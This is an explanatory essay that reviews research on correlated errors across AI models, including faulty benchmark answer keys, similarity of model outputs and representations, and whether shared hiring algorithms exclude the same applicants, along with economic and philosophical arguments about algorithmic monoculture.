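If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly will pick the same option and be marked wrong, so the leaderboard will show a shared error. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that 6.49 per cent of the questions in MMLU, the source of HELM's questions, contain errors.

A rough calculation shows how much faulty questions could raise error agreement. Suppose two models give the same wrong answer to every faulty question but choose at random among the three wrong options on the other questions they both miss. If they both miss 40 per cent of all questions, faulty ones make up 16 per cent of their shared errors and raise error agreement from 0.33 to 0.44. If they both miss only 22 per cent, faulty ones make up 30 per cent of shared errors and raise agreement to 0.53. More accurate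 models would therefore seem to agree more often when wrong, even if they were no more alike.

The real effect must be smaller, because some faulty questions are ambiguous and wouldn't lead every model to the same answer. On Hugging Face, where the chance level is lower, faulty questions would have to make up about a third of the errors shared by a typical pair of models to explain the average of 0.42.

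Faulty questions matter most on tests where leading models make few errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on several older tests, including the maths set GSM8K, faulty questions outnumber the errors that developers report for leading models.

Some researchers now use shared errors to decide which questions to inspect. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) took the medical questions on which all twelve of their main models differed from the official answer. They then looked for recurring patterns among those where at least eight models gave the same answer. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the answer key. The researchers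 treat these only as candidates for review, because models also share real mistakes. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same option 64 to 74 per cent of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced that rate to 26 or 27 per cent, so a common preference for certain option letters can't explain the agreement.

Models that share a convention can all be marked wrong on the same question, just as they can when the answer key is faulty. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which a whole panel of models agreed on an answer that the key rejected. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. On a third problem, all four models gave a chemical energy per mole, while the key gave it per gram.

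Kohli's results suggest that unclear questions are only part of the explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes, compared with 2.2 across all items.

Forecasting avoids the problem of faulty answer keys, because events determine the correct answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. However, the human figures come from earlier research, and errors also correlate because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong at once. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who always answer close to 50 per cent will have almost perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasons.

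### Newer models still fail together

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. That is more than twice as many joint failures as the correlations between pairs of models alone would predict.

On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, there was no question that every model got wrong. Lucky guesses partly explain this, because if 52 models all guessed at random, the chance that they would all miss a given question is about one in three million. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. Five language models marked the free answers, so shared marking errors could have affected that figure. Both results count only failures, and models that fail on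 the same question may give different wrong answers.

Models tend to make the same mistakes in at least one specialised subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

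### Is time always a river?

Many requests have no right answer, so there are no errors to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 such requests from real conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then embedded every reply and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity.

Individual models often repeated themselves. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some replies shared whole phrases. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. Their replies seemed to form two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

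In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities look high mainly because the original comparison was too easy. It used replies to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. But any two sensible replies to the same request will share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary. The researchers therefore compared replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8.

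Some of the effect remains. In the original paper, 61 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But that figure is for pairs of replies from the same model. The lowest average between different models is almost exactly the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. The evidence that models repeat themselves is therefore stronger than the evidence that different models give similar replies.

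The critics also dispute that the replies about time form two groups. They relabelled 2,150 of the original replies and found a river in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. Among newer models, a river appeared in 80.5 per cent of replies. Most replies therefore used the same image, so they still varied little. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tested. The models may simply reflect a human habit, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity, but nobody has collected a reliable set of human replies for comparison.

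Jiang and colleagues think changing how a model samples its words is part of the solution, but they also want changes to training, so that variety doesn't depend on users choosing the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request increases variety. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling images made the embeddings of the pooled replies spread across about three times as many dimensions. The most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the replies that a language model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the models' average replies moved apart much less than the individual replies did.

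### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on values, whereas the metaphor study has no human comparison. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, two replies expressed opposite values and a third was balanced. The fourth was a language model's default reply.

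The researchers focused on two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression. In every country, people's choices were spread widely around the balanced position. The 21 models wrote their own replies to the same requests, and GPT-4o placed these replies on the two scales. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people's scores fell in the range the models covered.

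Part of the difference in spread comes from the method. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two scales, while each model's score averaged over roughly three times as many. Averages over fewer requests vary more by chance, so people would look more diverse than models even if they were not. This chance variation can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way while people's scores centre on the middle. The comparison is still limited, because choosing a reply to read is a different task from writing one.

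The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded replies. It was also easy to change by prompting. When models wrote four separate replies to a request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. This rose to 60 per cent when the researchers asked for four replies "that represent diverse values".

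### Do similar representations cause similar mistakes?

Kim and colleagues suggest that shared representations, such as embeddings that researchers can translate between models, may help to explain shared errors. If so, models should be most alike inside when they give the same answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested this on 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions:

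| What the researchers compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Problems on which two models gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Problems on which they gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

The "decision" is the first layer from which a linear probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The researchers conclude that models take in a problem similarly but reason about it differently. They also found that, except in mathematics, models were more similar on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. The models could therefore be similar even when they were wrong, as were the materials models that all failed on unfamiliar molecules.

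Small differences between these high CKA scores may reflect the number of problems in each group. Two layers of pure noise with 4,096 neurons would score about 0.95 on 200 problems, by the formula from an earlier section. The drop to 0.274 is too large to explain this way, but it is hard to reconcile with the same study's figure of 0.917 for the similarity of deep layers. The drop also conflicts with *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, where rotations matched models at the final layer but not at the middle layers.

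The result for untrained networks is more secure, because the neighbour score, which has a very low chance level, is also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). A network with random weights still preserves crude features of a text, such as its length and repeated words, and two random networks probably preserve many of the same ones. Training replaces some of these with learned features, which can differ between models. High similarity alone therefore doesn't show that two models have learned the same thing. But trained models may still share something useful, since the swaps in *Plato's Key* worked between them.

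Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether networks that behave alike also have similar internal representations, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Two networks started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then had identical further training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracy came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their average CKA at two layers was only about 0.86. In a longer test with five pairs, the internal difference remained after 50,000 further updates.

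The behaviour matched less closely than the title suggests. After 10,000 updates, each network was wrong on about 1.5 per cent of images, so two networks with no errors in common would disagree on about 3 per cent. These disagreed on 2.7 per cent. If Mutlu measured both figures on the same images, the two networks rarely misread the same digit. Their accuracy had converged, but their mistakes and representations had not. This fits the idea that different representations go with different mistakes, although networks this small are weak evidence about language models.

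Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked for shared errors inside language models. They asked 15 models whether statements were true, and also trained linear probes to read the answer from the models' hidden states. Between pairs of models, the average correlation of errors was 0.25 for the outputs and 0.28 for the probes. Shared errors therefore appear in answers read from the hidden states as well as in the models' outputs. But the researchers trained the probes on labelled statements of the same kind, which could itself have led different probes to the same errors.

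They also show why mixing model families may not help much. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong in 4.2 per cent of cases. Using models from different families could reduce this to 3.3 per cent, if the correlation fell to 0.26, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found across families with one type of probe. But if those models were each wrong in 12 per cent of cases, both would again be wrong in about 4.2 per cent.

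Nobody has yet shown that pairs of models with more similar representations also share more mistakes, once we allow for accuracy and common ancestry. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a suitable design but compared written replies instead of hidden states. They measured how much better two models' replies compress together than apart, which reflects common patterns in the text. Across 38 models, pairs with less in common shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions. Similarity in meaning did not improve the prediction. They compared each pair with the other models on the same questions, so a faulty question that misleads every model can't explain the result. The common text patterns could still be a sign of common training data or ancestry rather than a cause of shared errors.

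Similar encodings may cause models to make similar judgements, but for now they are a poor way to predict those judgements. The most plausible link is through information that both models fail to encode. If neither model's hidden states distinguish a career break for illness from one for travel, neither model can treat the two applicants differently. But if both models encode the difference, one may still count it against an applicant while the other ignores it.

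## Are the same people turned down by every model?

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this doesn't help if the next employer's model makes the same mistake. Systemic exclusion occurs when every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Checking models one at a time can't detect it, because two models that each wrongly reject a fifth of good applicants have the same error rate whether they reject the same fifth or different ones.

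### Observed and expected failures

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divide the observed rate of universal failure by the rate we would expect if models failed independently:

H = (share of people whom every model fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Here f₁ is the share of people whom model 1 fails, f₂ is the share whom model 2 fails, and so on for all k models. Suppose two models each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of good applicants are rejected by both, and the ratio is 1. If the models are identical, both reject the same 20 per cent, and the ratio is 5.

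The highest possible ratio depends on how often the models fail. If two employers each reject 75 per cent of applicants, both reject 56 per cent when their decisions are independent and 75 per cent when their decisions are identical, so the ratio can't exceed 1.33. The ratio can therefore be low even when every employer rejects many of the same people.

The meaning of the ratio also depends on what counts as a failure. If every rejection counts, accurate models will have a high ratio because they turn down the same unsuitable people. Bommasani and colleagues point out, for example, that every law firm can justifiably reject someone who hasn't passed the bar exam.

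### Shared data and shared pretrained models

The 2022 study tested whether models that share components fail the same people more often. In one experiment, the researchers trained small groups of simple models on records about people, with each model in a group predicting something different. Using US census data, for example, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and another whether they had health insurance. The models in a group learned from either the same people's records or different people's records from the same source.

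Training on the same people generally raised the ratio but left the error rates almost unchanged, so accuracy figures would not have revealed the difference. There were exceptions, and the gap in the ratio closed as the datasets grew. In the census data, the ratio was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals, so an audit that compares only groups could miss people whom every model fails.

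Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. The researchers built classifiers to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Contrary to their expectations, classifiers trained from scratch had the highest ratio, followed by linear classifiers trained on CLIP's unchanged representations, then versions of CLIP with all weights retrained. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

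In tests with RoBERTa, a language model, linear classifiers again had a higher ratio than fully retrained models. These tests used unrelated collections of text, so they could compare only gender groups, not individuals. Linear classifiers all use the same representation, while retraining lets the representations diverge. We would expect the higher ratios if shared representations lead to shared failures, but the classifiers trained from scratch show that other influences can matter more.

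### What happens when one system improves?

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems from 2020 to 2022, before most companies had adopted language models. The systems recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces or the sentiment of a text. The researchers compared three systems on each of eleven datasets, and on every dataset all three failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If those errors had been independent, all three systems would have failed on 2.7 per cent of recordings. They all failed on 12.9 per cent, about 4.9 times as many.

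When a system improved, it corrected relatively few of the cases that every system got wrong. These made up 27 per cent of the mistakes it could have corrected, but only 10 per cent of those it did correct. On one set of reviews, Amazon's system corrected 78 cases that its two rivals also got wrong, but it made new mistakes on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number that all three got wrong didn't fall. The cases were recordings, pictures and reviews, and the researchers did not follow individual users over time.

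Some cases may be harder for any system. Toups and colleagues could fit their results by assuming that systems fail about 3.5 times as often as usual on roughly a quarter of cases, although they consider this rather extreme. With these figures, two models that each fail on 20 per cent of all cases would each fail on 70 per cent of the hard cases and about 3 per cent of the others. If their mistakes were independent within each group of cases, both would fail on about 12 per cent of all cases, roughly three times the 4 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent overall.

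All three systems sometimes failed on faces whose expressions human labellers agreed about, so difficulty doesn't explain all the shared failures. But on 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists were right or wrong together more consistently than two AI models were. On the images that both dermatologists diagnosed correctly, the models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. The models' joint failures were 8.2 percentage points more common than expected on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less common on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

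### Twenty firms and sixty CVs

Kim and colleagues used the 20 language models' ratings of 60 CVs to simulate a job market. All the firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. When 20 firms each use a different model, about 20 per cent of applicants get no interview. If every firm ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, would get none.

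If every firm used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview, compared with about 20 per cent if the firms used 20 different models. Choosing only models from one company, or only the latest model from each company, made exclusion somewhat more common, but much less so than using a single model did.

Random ranking is a very demanding standard, because competent recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, but their exclusion rate doesn't account for how well applicants fit the job. It also counts interviews rather than jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the number left jobless doesn't change (discussed in the next section).

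Models can also disagree about the same CV. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgements on 39 per cent of CVs. Some applicants could still be rejected by every model, since models that disagree about most applicants may all reject the weakest ones.

### Ten models before and after post-training

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines whether post-training makes models exclude the same people. The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models from different developers, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose which applicant to interview. The researchers generated the vacancies and applicants from US labour-market data, with ten pairs of applicants for each of 76 occupations.

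For each pair, the researchers made eight versions of one applicant by changing only the name, to signal a black or white man or woman, and the graduation year, to signal an age under 35 or over 45. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the order of the two applicants reversed in half the trials. Each model made 121,600 decisions in total.

Bone and colleagues count an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose them less than half the time. One of the two applicants has to lose each time, so if all ten models always made the same choice, about half of applicants would count as excluded. If each model independently favoured one applicant or the other, about 1 per cent would. The actual results fell between these extremes:

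| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Range across the eight demographic groups | 2.9–8.3% | 12.2–21.7% |
| Variation in choices explained by match with the vacancy | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation in choices explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Age was the main source of the differences between groups. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of older applicants on average, compared with 14.5 per cent of younger ones. All ten post-trained models were less likely to choose an applicant with an earlier graduation year, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training lowered older applicants' chances by 3.6 points on average. It lowered them in eight of the ten models, most of all in Granite 4, which went from no age bias to a 10-point bias against older applicants.

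The models tended to favour black and female applicants slightly. Post-training raised those groups' chances by 1.5 and 1.1 points, but a few models account for much of this.

Post-training widened the gap between the exclusion rates of the most and least excluded groups from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, which supports Bone and colleagues' conclusion that it increases inequality in exclusion. However, the ratio of the two rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8, so by that measure inequality decreased.

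The developer of Olmo 3 publishes intermediate versions of the model, so the researchers could see when the age bias grew. It rose from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers, and later stages hardly changed it. The same stage did the most to make the model choose applicants who matched the vacancy. This evidence from one model suggests that removing the stage would also make the model worse at screening.

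### Shared bias or shared recognition of merit?

Models might reject the same people because they share a prejudice or because they recognise the same weaknesses. Bone and colleagues separate these by comparing versions of the same applicant. Here is a simplified example with invented figures for how often two models choose each person:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, younger | 80% | 90% |
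| Ana, older | 70% | 70% |
| Ben, younger | 40% | 50% |
| Ben, older | 30% | 30% |

To isolate bias, we subtract the younger version's figure from the older version's. Both applicants' older versions score 10 points lower in model A and 20 points lower in model B, so the models share a bias against older applicants. To remove that bias, we average each person's versions. This gives Ana 75 per cent and Ben 35 in model A, and 80 and 40 in model B, so both models also prefer Ana for reasons unrelated to age. Bone and colleagues do this with all eight versions, using the young white man as the reference, and then calculate how strongly the biases, and separately the averages, correlate between pairs of models.

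Post-training raised the average correlation in bias by 0.092 and the correlation in the remaining preferences by 0.377. The researchers conclude that most of the extra exclusion comes from models agreeing about applicants' qualifications. But the differences between groups must come from names and graduation years, because the applicants are otherwise identical.

The evidence that models agree about merit is weaker than the evidence that they share an age bias. The averages reflect everything except the changed names and dates, so a shared preference for famous universities would look like agreement about merit. The study also measures merit only by similarities between embeddings, such as those of the applicant's job title and the title of the vacancy, and these measures leave more than 80 per cent of the variation in choices unexplained. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*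 (Castleman, 2026) found that many models did not consistently select the better-qualified candidate.

The low exclusion rate among base models may also be partly due to poor screening. The base versions of Granite 4 and Moonlight barely responded to how well an applicant's skills matched the vacancy. Models that choose almost at random rarely all reject the same person, but neither applicants nor employers would want that kind of variety.

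Even the age result has another possible explanation. If only the graduation year changes, a 55-year-old has the same job title as a 30-year-old, and a model might treat that as a sign of slow progress. Real older applicants would often list longer careers. The effect would still harm older people whose CVs resembled these profiles.

The 17.3 per cent figure depends heavily on the question the models were asked, and it doesn't estimate how many real applicants every employer would reject. When Bone and colleagues asked models to rate one applicant from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, exclusion rates across groups were again higher for post-trained models than for base models, but at 47 to 55 per cent compared with 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. The study used short synthetic profiles and only openly available models with 14 to 35 billion parameters that fit on one graphics processor. Large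 commercial models might behave differently. The study also didn't compare hidden states, so it doesn't show whether post-training makes models' internal representations more alike.

### Three million real applicants

There is evidence from an older kind of hiring algorithm, though no comparable study has followed real applicants through screening by language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 and were all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played short computer games, and pymetrics trained models to recommend those who played like an employer's current staff.

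The vendor reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so different employers' models used largely the same numbers about an applicant. This is similar to the linear classifiers that all used CLIP's representations as input.

Ten per cent of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so if their decisions had been independent, about 3 per cent of these people would have got none. Four per cent of the people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation, which was also more than expected. But only 522 people applied to ten positions, so 4 per cent is about 21 people.

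Applying more widely would have helped. When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But most people apply for only a few kinds of job. Applicants choosing among positions that attracted similar people would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

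Racial disparities were also clearer in individual positions than in the overall figures. US guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. Across all positions together, no racial group fell below that line. But in 10.6 per cent of the individual positions with enough data, the selection rate for Black applicants was below the line by a statistically significant margin, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants had applied to at least one of these positions.

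Bommasani and colleagues tested whether the repeated rejections came from sharing a vendor by comparing them with an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were roughly independent of one another. However, Kline and colleagues had designed the CVs to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on which applicants were weaker. Real applicants do differ in quality, so some would be rejected repeatedly even by employers that shared no software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality. A better test would compare the same people's results across several vendors, but they know of no workable way to get the other vendors' data.

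## Is it worse for everyone to use one model than to use many?

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or near-copies of it, while in a polyculture they rely on different ones. Critics of monoculture mainly argue that employers as a group end up hiring worse people and that the same people get rejected everywhere. These claims need different evidence, and fixing one problem may not fix the other.

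### A better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which neither firm can see. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter, who makes errors independently of the other firm's recruiter, or using a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

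In an invented example, Ana and Ben would both do a job well, and Chloe would not. A recruiter ranks Chloe first 20 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and last 50 per cent. An algorithm never ranks her first, and is equally likely to rank her second or last. In any ranking, Ana is as likely to be above Ben as below him.

If both firms use the algorithm, the first to hire always gets Ana or Ben. The second takes the next name on the same list, which is Chloe half the time. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each has a 75 per cent chance of a good hire.

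If both firms use recruiters, the first makes a good hire 80 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent it hires Chloe, so the second firm is certain to make a good hire. When the first firm hires well, the second firm's recruiter prefers the remaining good candidate to Chloe 65 per cent of the time. The second firm's chance of a good hire is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65, or 72 per cent, and the average for the two firms is 76 per cent.

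| Chance that a firm makes a good hire | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 76% | 72.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 90% | 75% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both drop from 76 to 75 per cent. The algorithm is better at picking one person, but once that person is hired, the shared list contains no new information about the remaining candidates, whereas a second recruiter provides a fresh opinion.

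Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such an algorithm exists for any level of recruiter accuracy under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

These conditions hold in some standard models of noisy ranking but not all. In one model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The losses in the paper's worked examples are small. In one example with three candidates, the two firms' hires are worth about 4 per cent less than if both had used recruiters. In another example, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552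 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, everyone gains when all the firms adopt it.

### How bad can it get?

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that the damage is limited. If any number of firms choose freely among private and shared rankings until no firm wants to switch, their hires are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible set of choices. In the example above, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a recruiter, and the firms' actual choices lead to hires worth about 8 per cent less in total. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

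The proof compares the people each firm would have hired under the best arrangement with those still available when its turn comes. If earlier firms have already taken people worth at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the actual hires are worth at least that much. Otherwise, firms could have gotten at least half of that value by switching rankings. No firm wanted to switch, so their actual hires must already be worth at least that much.

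In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan conclude from this that the option of a shared algorithm can do only modest harm. That seems too generous, since losing half the value would not be modest, but they are right that the loss should be well under half in most cases. The guarantee also requires every ranking to be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A ranking biased against older applicants violates this condition if it tends to place a slightly better older candidate below a younger one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the limit on the loss rises as such bias grows, and that there is no limit if the bias is unrestricted.

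### Closing every door to one person

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman focus on the person nobody hires, rather than on the value of the people firms do hire. They accept that an employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason doesn't usually wrong that person, because employers have no general duty to choose efficiently. The next employer will probably have different quirks. But if most employers use the same algorithm, one arbitrary pattern in its training data can bar someone from a large part of working life. They argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even a rule that serves employers' interests may not be justification enough.

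*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) builds on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it controls many opportunities and leaves few ways around it. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary society in which only warriors live well, and a contest at sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if the contest were fair and every child had the same training, those without a talent for fighting would have no other way to live well. The paper concludes that severe bottlenecks should be addressed even when their criteria are legitimate.

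They call the alternative algorithmic pluralism, which means that no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. On this view, variety among models, criteria or companies is only a means of keeping opportunity open. A single algorithm could be acceptable if it gave 99 per cent of people a good life and left out a different 1 per cent every year. It would not be acceptable for twenty companies to use models that all turned down the same people.

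### Three candidates and two firms

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people go without work whether firms use one model or many, because firms still have jobs to fill. When all firms use the same scores, the top applicants get many offers but can accept only one, so firms have to set a lower cutoff to fill their jobs.

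Hedden and Raghavan apply the point to individuals. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and we know nothing about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, Chloe goes without a job in the two of six possible orders that put her last, so her risk is 2 in 6.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely pairs. Chloe misses out in two situations:

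- The firm that hires first ranks Ana top (2 orders), and the other firm ranks Ben above Chloe (3 orders). That makes 6 pairs.
- The firm that hires first ranks Ben top (2 orders), and the other firm ranks Ana above Chloe (3 orders). That makes another 6.

Her risk is 12 in 36, again a third. Under polyculture, even someone whom every algorithm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm has a different favourite.

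The result depends on several assumptions. Both systems leave out the same number of people because the number of jobs is fixed, firms fill all of them, and nobody can hold two. Chloe's risk is the same under both only because every ranking is equally likely. Once rankings contain real information, the two systems leave out different people. In the earlier example, one person always goes without a job. When both firms use the algorithm, that person is Ana or Ben 50 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when both use recruiters. Peng and Garg find the same tendency in large markets, where monoculture more often leaves out people whom fully informed firms would have hired.

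They also find that monoculture has some advantages for applicants. Anyone who gets an offer from one firm gets offers from all of them, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. Sending more applications helps only under polyculture, which therefore favours people who can afford to apply widely. Among US college applicants in 2021–22, those who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

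Critics could answer that a fixed total doesn't show whether the same people lose out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond when people gain experience or qualifications, and that polyculture can be just as rigid. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates Ana, Ben, Chloe and the other ranks them Chloe, Ben, Ana. Ben is left without a job, and the same happens to him the next year if both firms reverse their rankings.

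This shows that polyculture doesn't guarantee turnover, but it doesn't show that the two systems are equally likely to trap someone. Jain and colleagues give the example of software that rejects people with gaps in their employment. If every firm uses it, each rejection lengthens the gap that caused it, so the applicant's record gets worse over time.

Another version of the objection is that using many models at least gives everyone a chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that giving everyone a chance can be less fair than giving some people none. If two candidates' merits call for 90 and 10 per cent chances of getting a job, giving it to the first outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin. This answer works only if the shared algorithm usually identifies the stronger candidate, which critics of these systems often doubt.

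### When a place for one person doesn't cost another theirs

In many decisions, one person can gain without another losing. For example, if two lenders each approve everyone above a certain score, fewer reliable borrowers are rejected by both when the lenders' mistakes are independent than when they use the same model.

Hedden and Raghavan accept this reasoning about fixed thresholds but say that, for hiring, it amounts to assuming that polyculture creates jobs. They see lending as similar, because lenders have a limited amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. Their argument seems weaker for loans, because a bank that finds another reliable borrower can often raise the money, while an employer with one vacancy can't hire two people. The argument applies even less to public benefits that go to everyone who qualifies. Approving one eligible person needn't displace another,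 and there may be no second agency to try.

CV screening is harder to classify. The number of jobs may be fixed, but the number of people who get at least one interview isn't, because one person can have several. This is why the simulated job market in the previous section could show far more people without an interview when all the firms used one model. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from some practice and encouragement, but they study hiring done entirely by algorithms. When people conduct the interviews, an interview is also a chance to correct the algorithm's mistake, so who gets one can change who gets hired.

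Even the number of jobs that firms fill may vary, because firms that use the same ranking may all pursue the same few candidates, and some of their searches may fail. Hedden and Raghavan mention this as a small caveat.

### What firms fail to find out

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously than exclusion. Peng and Garg show how large that loss can be. In their model of polyculture, each firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus an independent error. An applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so only the highest score matters. Suppose Ben is weaker than Ana but has a 25 per cent chance of outscoring her at any one firm. With enough firms, his highest score will almost never beat hers. As the number of firms grows, almost everyone they hire is among the best applicants, even if each firm's scores are poor. Under monoculture, adding firms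 doesn't improve the choice.

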